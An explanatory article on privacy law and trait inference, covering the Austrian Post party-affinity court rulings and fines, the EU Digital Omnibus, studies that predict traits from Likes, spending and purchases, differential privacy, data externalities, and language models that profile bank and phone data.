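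The first part of this argument is largely right statistically. The 40% figure describes 1,000 women as a group and doesn't identify which of them are interested. But the company had attached the figure to names to sell it, and a political party would have had no reason to pay for names if the figures were useless for choosing among them.

The Federal Administrative Court rejected the company's first appeal in November 2020. BDK Advokati's *Austria*, a law firm's summary of the ruling, describes the court's three tests, which concern the data's content, purpose and effect on the person. The affinities met all three because they contained a statement about a named person, were used to decide how parties would treat that person, and led to some people getting leaflets that others did not.

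The Supreme Court, which hears civil cases, reached the same conclusion in April 2021 in a lawsuit by a man whom the company had placed in the target group for advertising by the right-wing Freedom Party. The court distinguished between describing a group and marking a person as a member of one. It gave the example of a company that assigns the residents of a street to a class of purchasing power for advertising. The court rejected a legal scholar's argument that Austrian Post's probabilities were abstract averages merely "ascribed" to people.

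In December 2021, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof also rejected the company's comparison with election results. Austrian Post had linked its figures to named people, while an election analysis does not normally show how a particular person voted. The court added that a statement about a person is personal data even if it is false, so it did not need to determine how accurate the ratings were.

Group statistics can still be personal data if they reveal something about an individual. The Supreme Court said this depends on the size of the group, how far the data are aggregated and which characteristics they show. For example, if all 12 voters at a polling station chose the same party, the published total would reveal how each voted.

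### Estimated opinions as sensitive data

The courts also had to decide whether the ratings were special category data, which include data that reveal political opinions. The company argued that its ratings did not reveal anyone's opinion because it had derived them from other people's answers. The Supreme Court replied that the rule exists partly to protect people from discrimination, which they can suffer for opinions they are only presumed to hold. An employer who dislikes the Freedom Party might reject an applicant with a "high" rating even if the rating was wrong.

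The Verwaltungsgerichtshof agreed and added that indirect evidence of a political opinion is enough if an average outsider could recognise the opinion from it. The court also rejected the argument that only some combinations of high and low ratings reveal an opinion, because disliking every party, or being indifferent to all of them, is also a political attitude. Nor did it accept the company's argument that it had only classified people for marketing, because the company had sold the data to political parties.

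Austrian Post also relied on the GDPR's exception for substantial public interest. Austrian trade law allows address traders to use characteristics they ascribe to people through marketing analysis. But according to BDK Advokati, the Federal Administrative Court held that the economic interests of marketing companies are not a public interest under the GDPR. The remaining exception was consent, which the company had not sought.

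The Supreme Court accepted that data do not become sensitive merely because someone could draw vague conclusions from them. It did not have to decide whether the company could lawfully use a person's address and sex to estimate a political opinion, because the lawsuit concerned only the finished rating. Under these rulings, a supermarket that stores "probably votes Green" next to a customer's name is processing sensitive data. The rulings do not settle whether the customer's grocery list is also sensitive if a model could predict the same preference from it. The EU's Court of Justice has since ruled in other cases on data that indirectly reveal sensitive information.

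### Compensation and the fine

In August 2019, a regional court in Feldkirch awarded one person €800 for non-material damage, meaning non-financial harm such as distress. According to datenrecht.ch, a Swiss site on data law, the court held that Austrian law compensates only harm of a certain severity, not every unpleasant feeling. Awarding the same amount to all 2.2 million people would have cost the company €1.76 billion.

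The EU's Court of Justice considered the same issue in case C-300/21, in which a citizen claimed €1,000. He had felt upset and exposed on learning that the company had linked him to a party, although it had not passed his rating to anyone. According to the Court's summary, *Mere infringement of the GDPR does not give rise to a right* (2023), a claimant must show that the company broke the GDPR, that he or she suffered damage, and that the infringement caused it, so unlawful profiling alone is not enough. But the damage does not have to reach any threshold of seriousness, so national courts cannot impose a minimum like the one the Feldkirch court applied. They still decide the amount of compensation under national law.

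The Data Protection Authority fined Austrian Post €18 million in October 2019 for the party affinities and other violations. One of these was using, for marketing, data on how often people received parcels, which is closer to predicting traits from purchases than the party estimates were. The Federal Administrative Court discontinued the penalty proceedings, but the Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that decision and sent the case back. In December 2024, the lower court set the fine at €16 million, citing mitigating circumstances that arose during the long proceedings. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof reduced it to €13 million in June 2026, or about €5.90 for each person profiled.

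The company's mistake about group statistics also affected how much the court blamed it. According to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof's *RS Vwgh 2026/6/24 Ro 2025/04/0007* (2026), the company's data protection manager and data protection officer reviewed the product and wrongly concluded that the affinities were not personal data, so the company never checked whether they were sensitive. The court still found gross negligence but counted the review in the company's favour when setting the fine.

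The company had also argued that the fine should depend only on revenue connected with the unlawful conduct. According to the GRC Report, the court instead used the whole group's annual revenue. A fine based only on the connected revenue might be too small to deter a large company, which may earn little from a list that affects millions of people.

### The statistics behind a credit score

PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports on a man who had asked a credit bureau for his data. He argued that the statistical values behind his credit score were his personal data because they were linked to his age and place of residence. The Federal Administrative Court agreed in November 2025, less than two weeks before it settled the fine, and relied on the party affinity rulings.

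On 11 June 2026, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that decision. It confirmed that the score is personal data, but held that the general economic statistics used to calculate it are not. The same statistic may apply to many people, and using it to score one of them does not make it information about that person. In the earlier example, "40% of the women in this group are interested in Party A" would not be personal data, but the 40% recorded next to one woman's name would be.

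Under Austrian Post's method, a person's percentage is the same as their group's, so a woman who learned her own would also learn her group's. A credit score, by contrast, can combine many figures without revealing them. The man can therefore see his score but can't use his right to his own data to check the statistics behind it. The opposite ruling would also have had the odd effect of making a national average the personal data of everyone whose score depended on it.

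The GDPR also gives people a right to information about the logic of certain automated decisions, and the ruling did not exclude that right. But in a separate case decided the same day, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) held that the right applies only if a specific automated decision had a legal or similarly serious effect on the person. The possibility that someone used the score to make such a decision is not enough.

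### The Digital Omnibus

The definition of personal data on which these rulings depend may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. Under one amendment, information would not be personal data for an organisation that had no reasonably likely means of identifying the person, even if another organisation could.

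A retailer could send an analytics firm its customers' party scores under random code numbers and keep the list that links codes to names. The scores would remain personal data for the retailer but might not be for the firm. The amendment would not have helped Austrian Post, which stored its ratings with names and addresses.

Supporters of the package want to reduce the cost of complying with the rules. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining Digital Omnibus* that the package was presented as saving €5 billion by 2029. A practical argument for the new definition is that a firm may be unable to answer a customer who asks to see their records if it cannot tell whose records it holds.

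The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor opposed the change in a joint opinion. They were concerned about pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". Replacing names with codes doesn't stop companies from treating people differently. An advertiser can show someone a political advertisement through a code for their phone without learning their name.

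The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, sided with the data protection authorities on this point by keeping the current definition in the negotiating position it agreed in October 2026. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) adds that new wording would clarify pseudonymisation and when a person counts as identifiable. *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, from Sweden's main business federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, criticises the Council for retreating from simplification. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) objects instead that the Council's position still weakens data protection in other ways, such as by making personal data available for training AI.

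The Council can't begin negotiations with the European Parliament until the Parliament agrees its own position. In its *Ranking* (2026), the privacy group noyb analysed more than 1,000 amendments to the parts of the package on the GDPR and online privacy. In mid-November, the changes to the GDPR were still only planned, according to Turki's *Digitaler Omnibus*, so the existing definition continued to apply.

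## Studies that predict traits from Facebook Likes and spending

Neither Target nor Austrian Post published a test of how often its predictions were right. Academic researchers have published such tests, using volunteers who share their records and answer questions about themselves. The results suggest that sex, age and income are fairly easy to predict from what people like or buy, but personality is hard to predict. The studies also raise a consent problem, because a company can apply a model trained on volunteers to people who never volunteered.

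### Facebook Likes

Later researchers often compare their results with those of Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*. The team studied 58,466 American volunteers who used myPersonality, a Facebook app that gave psychological tests. The volunteers had an average of 170 Likes each, which are clicks that show approval of a page, such as one for a band, film or brand.

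The data formed a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 Likes, and nearly every entry was 0. A model with a separate weight for every column would fit coincidences. The team therefore used singular-value decomposition, a method that finds patterns of Likes that tend to occur together. It replaced each person's row with 100 numbers, called components, which measure how strongly the person's Likes follow each pattern. The prediction of age, for example, was then a weighted sum:

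age = α + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + … + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀

For traits with two possible values, such as sex, the team used logistic regression on the same components. It tested the models with ten-fold cross-validation. The team split the volunteers into ten groups, fitted each model on nine, predicted the traits of the tenth, and repeated this until each group had been the test group once.

The AUC was 0.95 for telling Black from white volunteers and 0.93 for telling men from women. It was 0.88 for telling gay from heterosexual men, 0.85 for telling Democrats from Republicans, 0.82 for telling Christians from Muslims, and 0.75 for telling gay from heterosexual women. For relationship status and the use of alcohol, drugs and cigarettes, it was between 0.65 and 0.73. The lowest AUC was 0.60, for predicting whether a volunteer's parents had separated before the volunteer turned 21.

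The paper describes the AUC of 0.88 as a correct result "in 88% of cases", which is easy to misread. Each case is a pair of men, one gay and one heterosexual, and the model only has to tell which is which. In the sample, 4.3% of the men counted as gay. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that finds 60% of the gay men also flags about 8% of the others. Out of 10,000 men, the model would flag about 258 who are gay and 760 who are not, so only about 25% of the flagged men would be gay. Kosinski and colleagues warn that such a prediction could endanger someone's freedom or life even if it is wrong.

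The labels for sexual orientation came from the "Interested in" field of the Facebook profile. Men who kept their orientation secret had probably left the field blank or filled it in falsely, so the test shows little about how well the model would work on them. They may also like different pages than men who are open about it.

Fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so the model relied mostly on popular pages that were each weak evidence, such as the one for Britney Spears. Users would therefore not have hidden much by avoiding obvious pages. Some associations had no obvious explanation, such as the one between liking curly fries and scoring high on an intelligence test. Only 1,350 volunteers had taken that test, so some of these associations may be coincidences. Cross-validation tested the model as a whole, not the association between each Like and a trait.

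### Personality from bank payments

Gladstone, Matz and Lemaire (2019), in *Can Psychological Traits Be Inferred from Spending?*, took a similar approach with bank records. They recruited 2,193 users of a British money-management app and matched a year of their payments, about two million, to their answers on a short questionnaire. Their model used the share of each person's spending that went to each of 279 categories, such as furniture stores or insurance. Using shares instead of amounts helped to separate people's tastes from their wealth. The team also sorted 658 merchants into 34 topics, such as fast food and coffee shops. They predicted each trait with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

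The questionnaire measured the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Scores predicted from spending had an average correlation of 0.15 with actual scores on these traits, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was higher for materialism, at 0.33. Across all the traits, including self-control, the average correlation was 0.19 for the spending model, 0.11 for a model that used only age and sex, and 0.20 for a model that combined spending, age and sex.

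A correlation r is easier to compare with an AUC when converted to the chance that the model puts two randomly chosen people in the right order. If predicted and actual scores follow a joint bell curve, that chance is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019), which studied 2,623 Americans, is the source of one result in the table.

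| Trait | Records | Correlation | Two people in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Facebook Likes | 0.75 | 77% |
| Openness | Facebook Likes | 0.43 | 64% |
| Income | Likes and status updates | up to 0.43 | 64% |
| Materialism | Bank payments | 0.33 | 61% |
| Openness | Bank payments | 0.12 | 54% |

A company that used bank payments to choose the more open of two customers would be right only slightly more often than the 50% expected from guessing. That accuracy doesn't show whether advertising matched to personality persuades anyone.

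Gladstone and colleagues suggest that Likes reveal more about personality because people use them to show others who they are, while they make most payments in the course of daily life. Much of a person's spending goes on bills and groceries, and some of it is for a partner or children. A bank record also usually shows only the shop, so a £60 payment to Tesco looks the same whether it bought wine for a party or a week of dinners for one.

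The correlations were weak partly because the questionnaire had only two questions for each Big Five trait, but correcting for this raised the average only from 0.15 to 0.21. The size of the training data may matter more. Kosinski and colleagues had personality scores for 54,373 people, about 25 times as many as the spending study, so the two studies don't show how Likes and payments would compare on the same people.

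Materialism is easier to predict because it is partly an attitude to spending. One of the three questions used to measure it was whether the person would be happier if they could afford to buy more things. Materialistic people spent a larger share of their money on jewellery and gave less to charity. Extraverts spent more on eating and drinking out, but many other people also spend more on this, such as those who travel for work or hate cooking.

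### Income, sex and race from brands

Bertrand and Kamenica (2020), in *Coming apart?*, used much more detailed data on consumption, from annual American surveys between 1992 and 2016, each with 15,000 to 22,000 respondents. The surveys asked thousands of questions about which products and brands people bought, used or owned, such as dishwashers and Dijon mustard. They wanted to know whether social groups were growing apart culturally, and they measured the distance between two groups by how often a model could guess which one a person belonged to. They trained three kinds of model on 70% of the people and tested the combined predictions on the other 30%.

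The combined model correctly classified people as having high or low income 85% to 89% of the time. It identified sex almost perfectly. Its accuracy in distinguishing white from non-white people rose from about 79% in 1992 to 87% in 2016. The single brand that best predicted high income in any year was the iPhone in 2016, when knowing only whether someone owned one gave the right answer 69.8% of the time. In 2009, the full list of television programmes a person watched was enough to tell liberals from conservatives 71% of the time.

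These tests were easier than a retailer's task. Each had equal numbers from the two groups, so a random guess had a 50% chance of being right. The income test compared only the top and bottom quarters of households of the same type. It left out the middle half, who are harder to classify and whom a retailer would also have to score.

Surveys also record things that purchase records omit. In 2004, 76% of the women in the survey said they used lipstick or lip gloss, but only 21% of the women in another dataset, whose members scanned their purchases, had bought any. Bertrand and Kamenica could not identify sex perfectly from the purchase data. A woman may have bought her lipstick the year before or received it as a gift, so a model that uses only recent purchases misses it.

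### Amazon purchases

Berke, Pentland and colleagues (2025) repeated this kind of test with real purchases in *Measuring risks inherent to our digital economies using Amazon purchase histories*. They used 1.8 million purchases by 4,248 American Amazon customers who had shared their histories and answered a survey. The model used only whether a customer had ever bought something in each of 1,619 product categories. They trained it on 80% of the customers and tested it on the rest.

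The AUC was 0.91 for being female, 0.87 for being 55 or older, 0.81 for being Black and 0.73 for smoking. The AUC for smoking was the same as in the 2013 study of Facebook Likes, although the Amazon survey asked whether anyone in the household smoked. For marijuana use, alcohol use and diabetes, the AUC was between 0.61 and 0.63.

A product can be strong evidence of a trait but raise the AUC only slightly, because it helps identify only the people who buy it. Buying a container for used needles was associated with more than 7 times the odds of diabetes in the household, and buying rolling papers with more than 30 times the odds of marijuana use. Sex is easier to predict because nearly everyone buys something associated with being a man or a woman, such as clothes. To give the model this information, the team added "men" or "women" to a product's category when the word appeared in the product's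 title.

Shared accounts also made prediction harder. When Berke and colleagues kept only people who lived alone and did not share an account, the AUC for diabetes rose from 0.61 to 0.82. The 0.82 figure is less certain, because the full sample had only 516 customers with diabetes in the household and the restricted sample had fewer.

The team calls its results lower bounds, because Amazon has far more data and could use better models, including language models that read product titles. For several traits, accuracy was still rising as the team added the last of its product categories. The results may therefore understate what Amazon could infer about regular customers. But the study excluded customers who had bought fewer than 50 different products. A model has less data on these customers, so the results may overstate what Amazon could infer about people who shop there only occasionally.

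### A minority that discloses

The volunteers in these studies agreed to share their data, but the people a company later scores with such a model did not. If a few people disclose a trait, a company can learn which visible habits go with it and infer the trait in everyone else with those habits. Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum, who study the ethics of information technology, called this the "tyranny of the minority" in 2014. Someone who declines to say whether she has diabetes keeps her answer out of the training data, but the company can still estimate it.

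The minority can be very small. Amazon had about 180 million Prime members in the United States in 2024, about 42,000 for every participant in the study by Berke and colleagues. A model trained on the participants' data would work on Prime members to the extent that they shop in the same way. No single volunteer could have prevented this by withholding their data, since a model trained on the other 4,247 would be almost identical.

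Mühlhoff says the others lose "predictive privacy", which a company violates if it uses other people's data to predict sensitive information about a person without that person's knowledge or against their will. The law mostly protects personal data, and a trained model may not contain any. The GDPR applies when a company uses the model to score an identifiable person, but it may not cover the sale of the model to that company. Similarly, the Austrian ruling on credit scores in June 2026 treated a man's score as his personal data, but not the general statistics behind it.

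Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier have therefore proposed extending the GDPR's principle of purpose limitation, which restricts organisations from using personal data collected for one purpose for another, to cover trained models. An insurer could not, under this proposal, screen applicants with a model that a hospital had trained to study depression. The rule would be most effective for models that are hard to reproduce. A retailer with enough labelled data on its customers could train a new model, and nobody can withdraw a correlation that a journal has published.

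### Differential privacy

One way to protect the volunteers is differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that Cynthia Dwork and other computer scientists introduced in 2006. It limits how much the result of an analysis can depend on any one person's data. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's record, and let M be an analysis that includes some randomness. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

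Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

If ε is 0.1, including someone's record can make any result at most about 10.5% more probable. A smaller ε gives more protection but requires more noise.

Suppose researchers ask 10,000 buyers of a foot cream whether they have diabetes. Each buyer uses a private random device that makes her give the true answer with a probability of 75% and the false one with a probability of 25%. A "yes" is then three times as likely from a buyer with diabetes as from one without it, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. If 30% of the buyers have diabetes, about 40% will answer "yes". The researchers know how much noise the device adds, so they can solve

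0.40 = 0.25 + 0.5p

and recover the 30%, usually to within 2 percentage points. They learn much less about any one buyer. If she answers "yes", the probability that she has diabetes rises from 30% to 56%, and she can plausibly say that the device made her do it.

From the survey, they can also estimate that a woman who never took part but buys the cream next week has about a 30% chance of having diabetes. A store can use that figure to decide what to advertise to her. Making the survey more private would not prevent this, because the method is meant to protect the participants while preserving the general pattern.

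Dwork illustrates this limit with a smoker and his insurer. A medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, and the insurer, which knows the man smokes, raises his premium. The finding has cost him money, but the study would have reached it without his data, so under differential privacy the study has not leaked his information. He may also benefit from the finding if it persuades him to stop smoking.

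### Whether inference violates privacy

This distinction mattered in a dispute over the 2020 United States census, for which the Census Bureau used differential privacy. Kenny and colleagues used the records of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina to test a method that predicts people's race or ethnicity from their surname and address. The predictions were as accurate with the new census data as with the old. The researchers concluded that the new system might not protect everyone's privacy.

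Ten computer scientists, including Bun, Desfontaines and Dwork, replied in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (2021) that this was a mistake. They argue that the method had learned a relation between names, places and ethnicity, not what any particular person had told the census. If a woman moves across the country, the method's prediction of her ethnicity may change even though her ethnicity has not. They compare this to using research done before a smoker was born to infer that he has a raised risk of cancer. Calling such an inference a privacy violation, they write, "is to define science to be a privacy attack".

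This is convincing as a defence of the census. A statistical agency can't publish useful figures about a population without helping people make better guesses about its members. Such guesses can also be useful. American regulators have used the same surname-and-address method to look for racial discrimination in lending, where lenders are often not allowed to record a borrower's race.

The argument is weaker as a defence of a company that uses the pattern to score its customers. In the smoker example, the insurer already knows that the man smokes, and the example leaves open how it found out. A store gets the equivalent information from purchases that customers let it record in return for a discount. A prediction can also be about a person even if different inputs would change it, just as a diagnosis is about the patient even though different test results would change it. Austrian Post made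 a similar argument about its party ratings, and the courts rejected it because the company had attached the ratings to named people.

Mühlhoff addresses a partly different question from Bun and colleagues. Differential privacy concerns what a dataset reveals about the people in it, while predictive privacy concerns what a company may do with a pattern learned from the dataset to anyone, including people who were never in it. A store could therefore fully satisfy differential privacy and still violate predictive privacy.

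### When one person's sale exposes another

Economists call the effect on others an externality, a cost that a transaction imposes on someone outside it. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) analyses a market in which a company buys data from people whose traits are correlated. The paper measures how much the company learns about a person by how much the data reduce the average squared error of the company's estimate of that person's traits.

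Suppose a company would pay up to $100 for complete information about each of two sisters. Ann values her privacy at $50 and Beth values hers at $200. If their traits were unrelated, Ann would sell her data and Beth would not, which would be the best outcome for the sisters and the company combined.

Now suppose the sisters' traits have a correlation of 0.9. Ann's data then reveal 0.9², or 81%, of what there is to know about Beth. Beth can protect only the remaining 19%, which is worth $38 to her, so she will sell her data for that price. If Ann expects Beth to sell, she will likewise accept 19% of $50, or $9.50. The company gets information it values at $200 for $47.50, while the sisters lose privacy they value at $250.

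The company pays Beth $38, even though the last 19% of the information about her is worth only $19 to it, because her sale also lowers Ann's price by $40.50. The company gains $50 less than the sisters' lost secrecy is worth, so the three would be better off in total if nobody could sell data. If Beth valued her secrecy at only $90, the trade would create $60 of value overall. The company would gain about $173, but the sisters would still lose about $113 between them.

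In Acemoglu and colleagues' example, the correlation is close to 1, which drives both prices almost to zero. Data are cheap there even when people value their privacy highly, because other people's data already reveal most of the same information. This undermines the common argument that people must care little about privacy because they give their data away for almost nothing.

Choi, Jeon and Kim published a related model in 2019, in which companies also collect too much data because each person's data reveal something about others. The model assumes that all consumers are alike. Acemoglu and colleagues find that the inefficiency is limited in that case and becomes more serious when data from people who care little about privacy reveal information about people who care a lot. Competition between companies does not solve the problem and can make it worse.

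A tax set separately for each person could correct the prices, but it would be impractical. The paper also proposes a mediator that removes from each person's data whatever is correlated with other people's. For Ann and Beth, the mediator would pass on only the part of Ann's data that is unrelated to Beth's. The company would learn nothing about Beth from that part, but it would also learn only 19% of what there is to know about Ann. To calculate that part exactly, the mediator would also need Beth's data, so Beth would have to trust the mediator.

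In this model, the company already knows how the sisters' traits are related. A retailer that trains a predictive model on volunteers instead pays to learn how purchases and traits are related, and can then apply what it learns to millions of people. Each volunteer is easy to replace, which also keeps the price of a record low. People who never volunteered may be helped rather than harmed, for example if the model predicts a disease early enough for treatment.

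### The limits of what data can reveal

Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) argue in *Countering Privacy Nihilism* that many impressive predictions depend on conceptual overfitting, meaning fitting a complex concept to data that represent it poorly or have nothing to do with it. They reject what they call privacy nihilism, the conclusion of some privacy scholars that AI can infer "everything from everything", so laws that give special protection to sensitive data no longer make sense.

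One study claimed to find signs of depression in the colours of people's social media photos. The researchers paid online workers to complete a depression questionnaire, used the answers to label them depressed or healthy, and trained a model to predict the label from their photos. At best, the model predicted how people would answer the questionnaire. That falls short of a diagnosis, for which clinicians also use interviews, medical histories and examinations.

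Errors can also accumulate when a model infers one trait and then uses it to infer another, which Engelmann and Nissenbaum call proxy hopping. For example, a lender might estimate income from purchases and then use that estimate to predict whether a borrower will repay. If each step has a correlation of 0.5 and purchases are related to repayment only through income, the correlation between purchases and repayment is 0.25.

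The published results support the critics' claim that inference has limits. Likes predicted parental separation with an AUC of only 0.60, and a year of bank payments was almost no help in predicting openness. Their criticism of accuracy figures is less persuasive when the label is a plain fact, such as whether someone is pregnant, because a held-out test can measure how often the model is right. A company can also make money from a prediction without knowing why a purchase predicts a trait, and an inaccurate prediction can harm someone as much as an accurate one.

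Engelmann and Nissenbaum accept that inference weakens laws that depend only on the type of data. They would keep the categories of data but also take into account whom the data are about, who sends them, who receives them and on what conditions. These elements come from contextual integrity, Nissenbaum's theory that privacy means an appropriate flow of information. Under such a rule, a pharmacy could give a manufacturer a list of customers who had bought a faulty glucose meter so that the manufacturer could send replacements, but could not give the same list to a life insurer.

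## Language models that read purchase histories

The models in the previous studies learned from people who had disclosed the trait, such as survey volunteers. A company can do without such data by using a general language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Such a model has already learned from a vast amount of text that, for example, people who buy nappies often have babies and people who buy containers for used needles often inject insulin. The company gives the model a list of purchases and asks what kind of person made them.

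A logistic regression estimates the probability of a trait that the analyst chose in advance. A language model can also generate a description that the analyst didn't specify, such as "education-focused parent of a school-age child", and a reason for it. The reason gives the customer something specific to dispute, but it is also generated text and may not describe how the model produced the guess.

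A drawback of working without labels is that a company can't check a language model's estimates against its own customers. An analyst with labelled customers can count how many buyers of a foot cream have diabetes, whereas a language model bases its estimate on what people have written about such products.

### A Japanese bank's profiles

*From "Who Is This User?" to "What Does This Purchase Mean?"* (Mitsuhashi, Morimura and Ito, 2026) describes a system that profiles tens of millions of customers of a major Japanese bank for marketing. The researchers work at CyberAgent, a Tokyo company. Before the bank adopted the system, its staff read individual customers' transactions and wrote short descriptions by hand, which was practical for only a few audiences.

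The bank could automate this by having a language model read each customer's history. The team estimates that this would cost between a tenth of a cent and one cent per customer, or $10,000 to $100,000 for the whole bank, and the bank would have to pay again each time it updated the profiles. The model might also describe similar customers in different words, which would make it hard to find them with one search.

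The system instead interprets each common kind of payment once and reuses the result for every customer with such a payment. At the bank, a kind of payment, or pattern, combines the other party's name with whether the customer paid or received the money. For example, a customer who pays a music school is probably a student or a parent, while a customer the school pays is probably a teacher.

First, the system identifies the business behind each abbreviated name on a bank record, searching the web if necessary, and discards ambiguous names. The language model then chooses from a fixed list of attributes, such as occupation and having children, and adds descriptions in its own words. It also estimates how common each description is among people with that purchase pattern. Finally, the system groups similar descriptions under about 149 tags that the bank's marketers can search.

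One of the businesses offers housekeeping, babysitting and care for the elderly. When a customer paid the business, the model's top prediction was a busy parent in a two-income household (estimate 0.45), followed by someone caring for an elderly relative (0.25). When the business paid the customer, the top prediction was an employee, followed by a freelancer.

About 50,000 patterns account for 95% of the bank's transactions, so the model interprets about 1/600 as many items as it would if it read every customer's history. The team estimates that this costs about 1/300 as much as the customer-by-customer method, which would reduce the estimate above to between $33 and $333. Even $100,000 is not much for a bank of this size, so the main advantage may be that the bank can update its profiles often.

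After the system discards ambiguous names, the patterns cover 82.6% of transactions. Mitsuhashi and colleagues state that more than 99.9% of customers have at least one interpreted transaction, but they calculated this figure by assuming that every customer has about five transactions in six months, each with an independent 82.6% chance of being covered. A customer with only one transaction would have a 17.4% chance of it not being covered, so the true share is probably lower. Five transactions also provide little information for a profile.

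Like Austrian Post's party ratings, these profiles assign each customer a figure that describes a group. Austrian Post based its percentages on survey answers, but here the language model generates the number, and the team does not claim that it is a calibrated probability.

### Tests against survey answers

The bank's data are confidential, so the team tested accuracy on the Amazon purchase histories that Berke and colleagues had collected along with survey answers. The team compared the same language model's predictions about each person from a profile built by the new method with its predictions directly from the person's list of purchases. The table gives the AUC for each.

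| Trait or event | From the profile | From the purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Became pregnant | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Had a child | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Wheelchair use | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Diabetes | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Marijuana use | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Divorce | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Alcohol use | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Smoking | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Moved house | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Lost a job | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Both methods had an average AUC of 0.611. The difference between them was not statistically significant, but a test on only ten traits could easily miss a real difference. The profiles did worse on pregnancy and births, the easiest traits to predict. Neither method reliably beat guessing on divorce or job loss.

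Berke and colleagues trained a model on labelled customers and reached an AUC of 0.73 for smoking, far above the language model's 0.53. For diabetes, the two did about equally well. The comparison is rough because the samples differ. It suggests that a language model can replace labels when the link between a product and a trait is common knowledge, as with needle containers and diabetes, but that training on labelled customers also picks up links that few people write about.

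Even with the AUC of 0.78 for pregnancy, only about 6% of the women flagged would be pregnant if the threshold were set to find 60% of pregnant women. This estimate assumes that 2% of women are pregnant and that the scores of pregnant and other women follow bell curves of equal width. The system also ignores the dates of purchases. The histories ran from 2018 to 2022 and the survey asked about events in 2021, so the predictions may have relied partly on things bought after the birth. Target wanted to find women in the second trimester, which is much harder.

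Mitsuhashi and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They used the same language model to build the profiles and to judge them, and they did not compare the system with a conventional model trained on labels. The test of the ten traits included only people who had reported at least one of them. The method concentrates on common patterns, so it can miss rare purchases, which may be the most revealing.

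The researchers also note that inferring attributes from purchases "shares structure with an attribute-inference attack", in which someone uses a person's available records to deduce something the person has not disclosed. The technical steps are the same, so marketing differs from an attack in whether the company has permission and how it uses the result. The researchers left sexual orientation out of the list of attributes and kept the bank's data on the bank's own computers. They relied on the bank's existing customer agreements for consent.

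Keeping the data in the bank protects customers from outsiders, but not from the bank's own use of the profiles. Leaving one attribute off the list does little to keep out other sensitive subjects when the model can write its own descriptions. For example, one tag from the Amazon data was "recently initiated new medication or medical treatment regimen".

### Guessing income and expertise

In *πCreds*, Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues (2026) propose using such inferences to benefit the customer. A language model on protected hardware would read someone's records and issue a certificate containing only its conclusion. A review site could then learn that a reviewer knows a lot about electronics without seeing the reviewer's purchases.

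The team tried eight small and medium-sized open models on the same Amazon data, giving them 10, 20 or 50 purchases at a time. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was the best at inferring people's traits. When placing households in one of six income brackets, from under $25,000 to $150,000 or more, it was off by an average of 1.23 brackets with 10 purchases, 1.61 with 20 and 1.63 with 50. These figures exclude purchases under $10.

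If the six brackets were equally common, always answering "bracket 3" would give an average error of 1.5 brackets, so the test provides little evidence that this model could infer income. The larger model that Mitsuhashi and colleagues used had an average error of about 1.25 brackets when it read the purchases directly. Breckenridge and colleagues chose small models because they are cheap to run and open to inspection, so their results don't show what the best models can do.

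The model rated people's familiarity with electronics from 1 to 10. The survey had not measured expertise, so the team used the ratings of three more powerful models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, as the correct answers. These models disagreed with each other by one or two points, and the team counted only the distance to the nearest of their ratings. The small model seemed much better at this task, with an average error of 0.45 for 20 or 50 purchases, but this shows only that it agreed with larger models and doesn't establish whether any of them could recognise an expert.

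Such a rating is also easy to manipulate. The team took histories of 20 purchases, which cost about $550 in total, and added purchases chosen to mislead the model. Spending $20 on these added purchases raised the average error from 0.45 to 1.24 points, and spending $100 raised it to 1.75.

### Inferences from a phone

Language models can draw similar conclusions from photos and calendars, which older advertising systems could not easily analyse. For *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026), Radway, Robert and colleagues paid 465 American adults $15 each to install PRIVA-SEE, an app designed to imitate what an advertising company could do. The app collected their contacts, calendar entries, current location and ten photos, but no separate purchase history. Language models drafted guesses about each participant, then selected the five that seemed most sensitive,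 specific and likely to be correct.

Participants rated 48.8% of these inferences as accurate, 16.7% as somewhat accurate, and 30.9% as somewhat or extremely inaccurate. The most common subjects were location (24.7%) and finances (17.4%). Others included medical conditions (8.5%), religion (4.5%), mental health (2.6%), politics (2.4%), sexual orientation (1.4%) and reproductive health (0.3%). Some inferences belonged to more than one category, so at most about 20% concerned the last six subjects.

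Some of the accurate inferences involved little prediction. The app told one participant that they had ADHD and took the drug Concerta, after finding calendar entries about taking Concerta. Such an inference can still harm someone who let an app see their calendar without thinking about what was in it, but it doesn't show that the model can detect ADHD from indirect signs.

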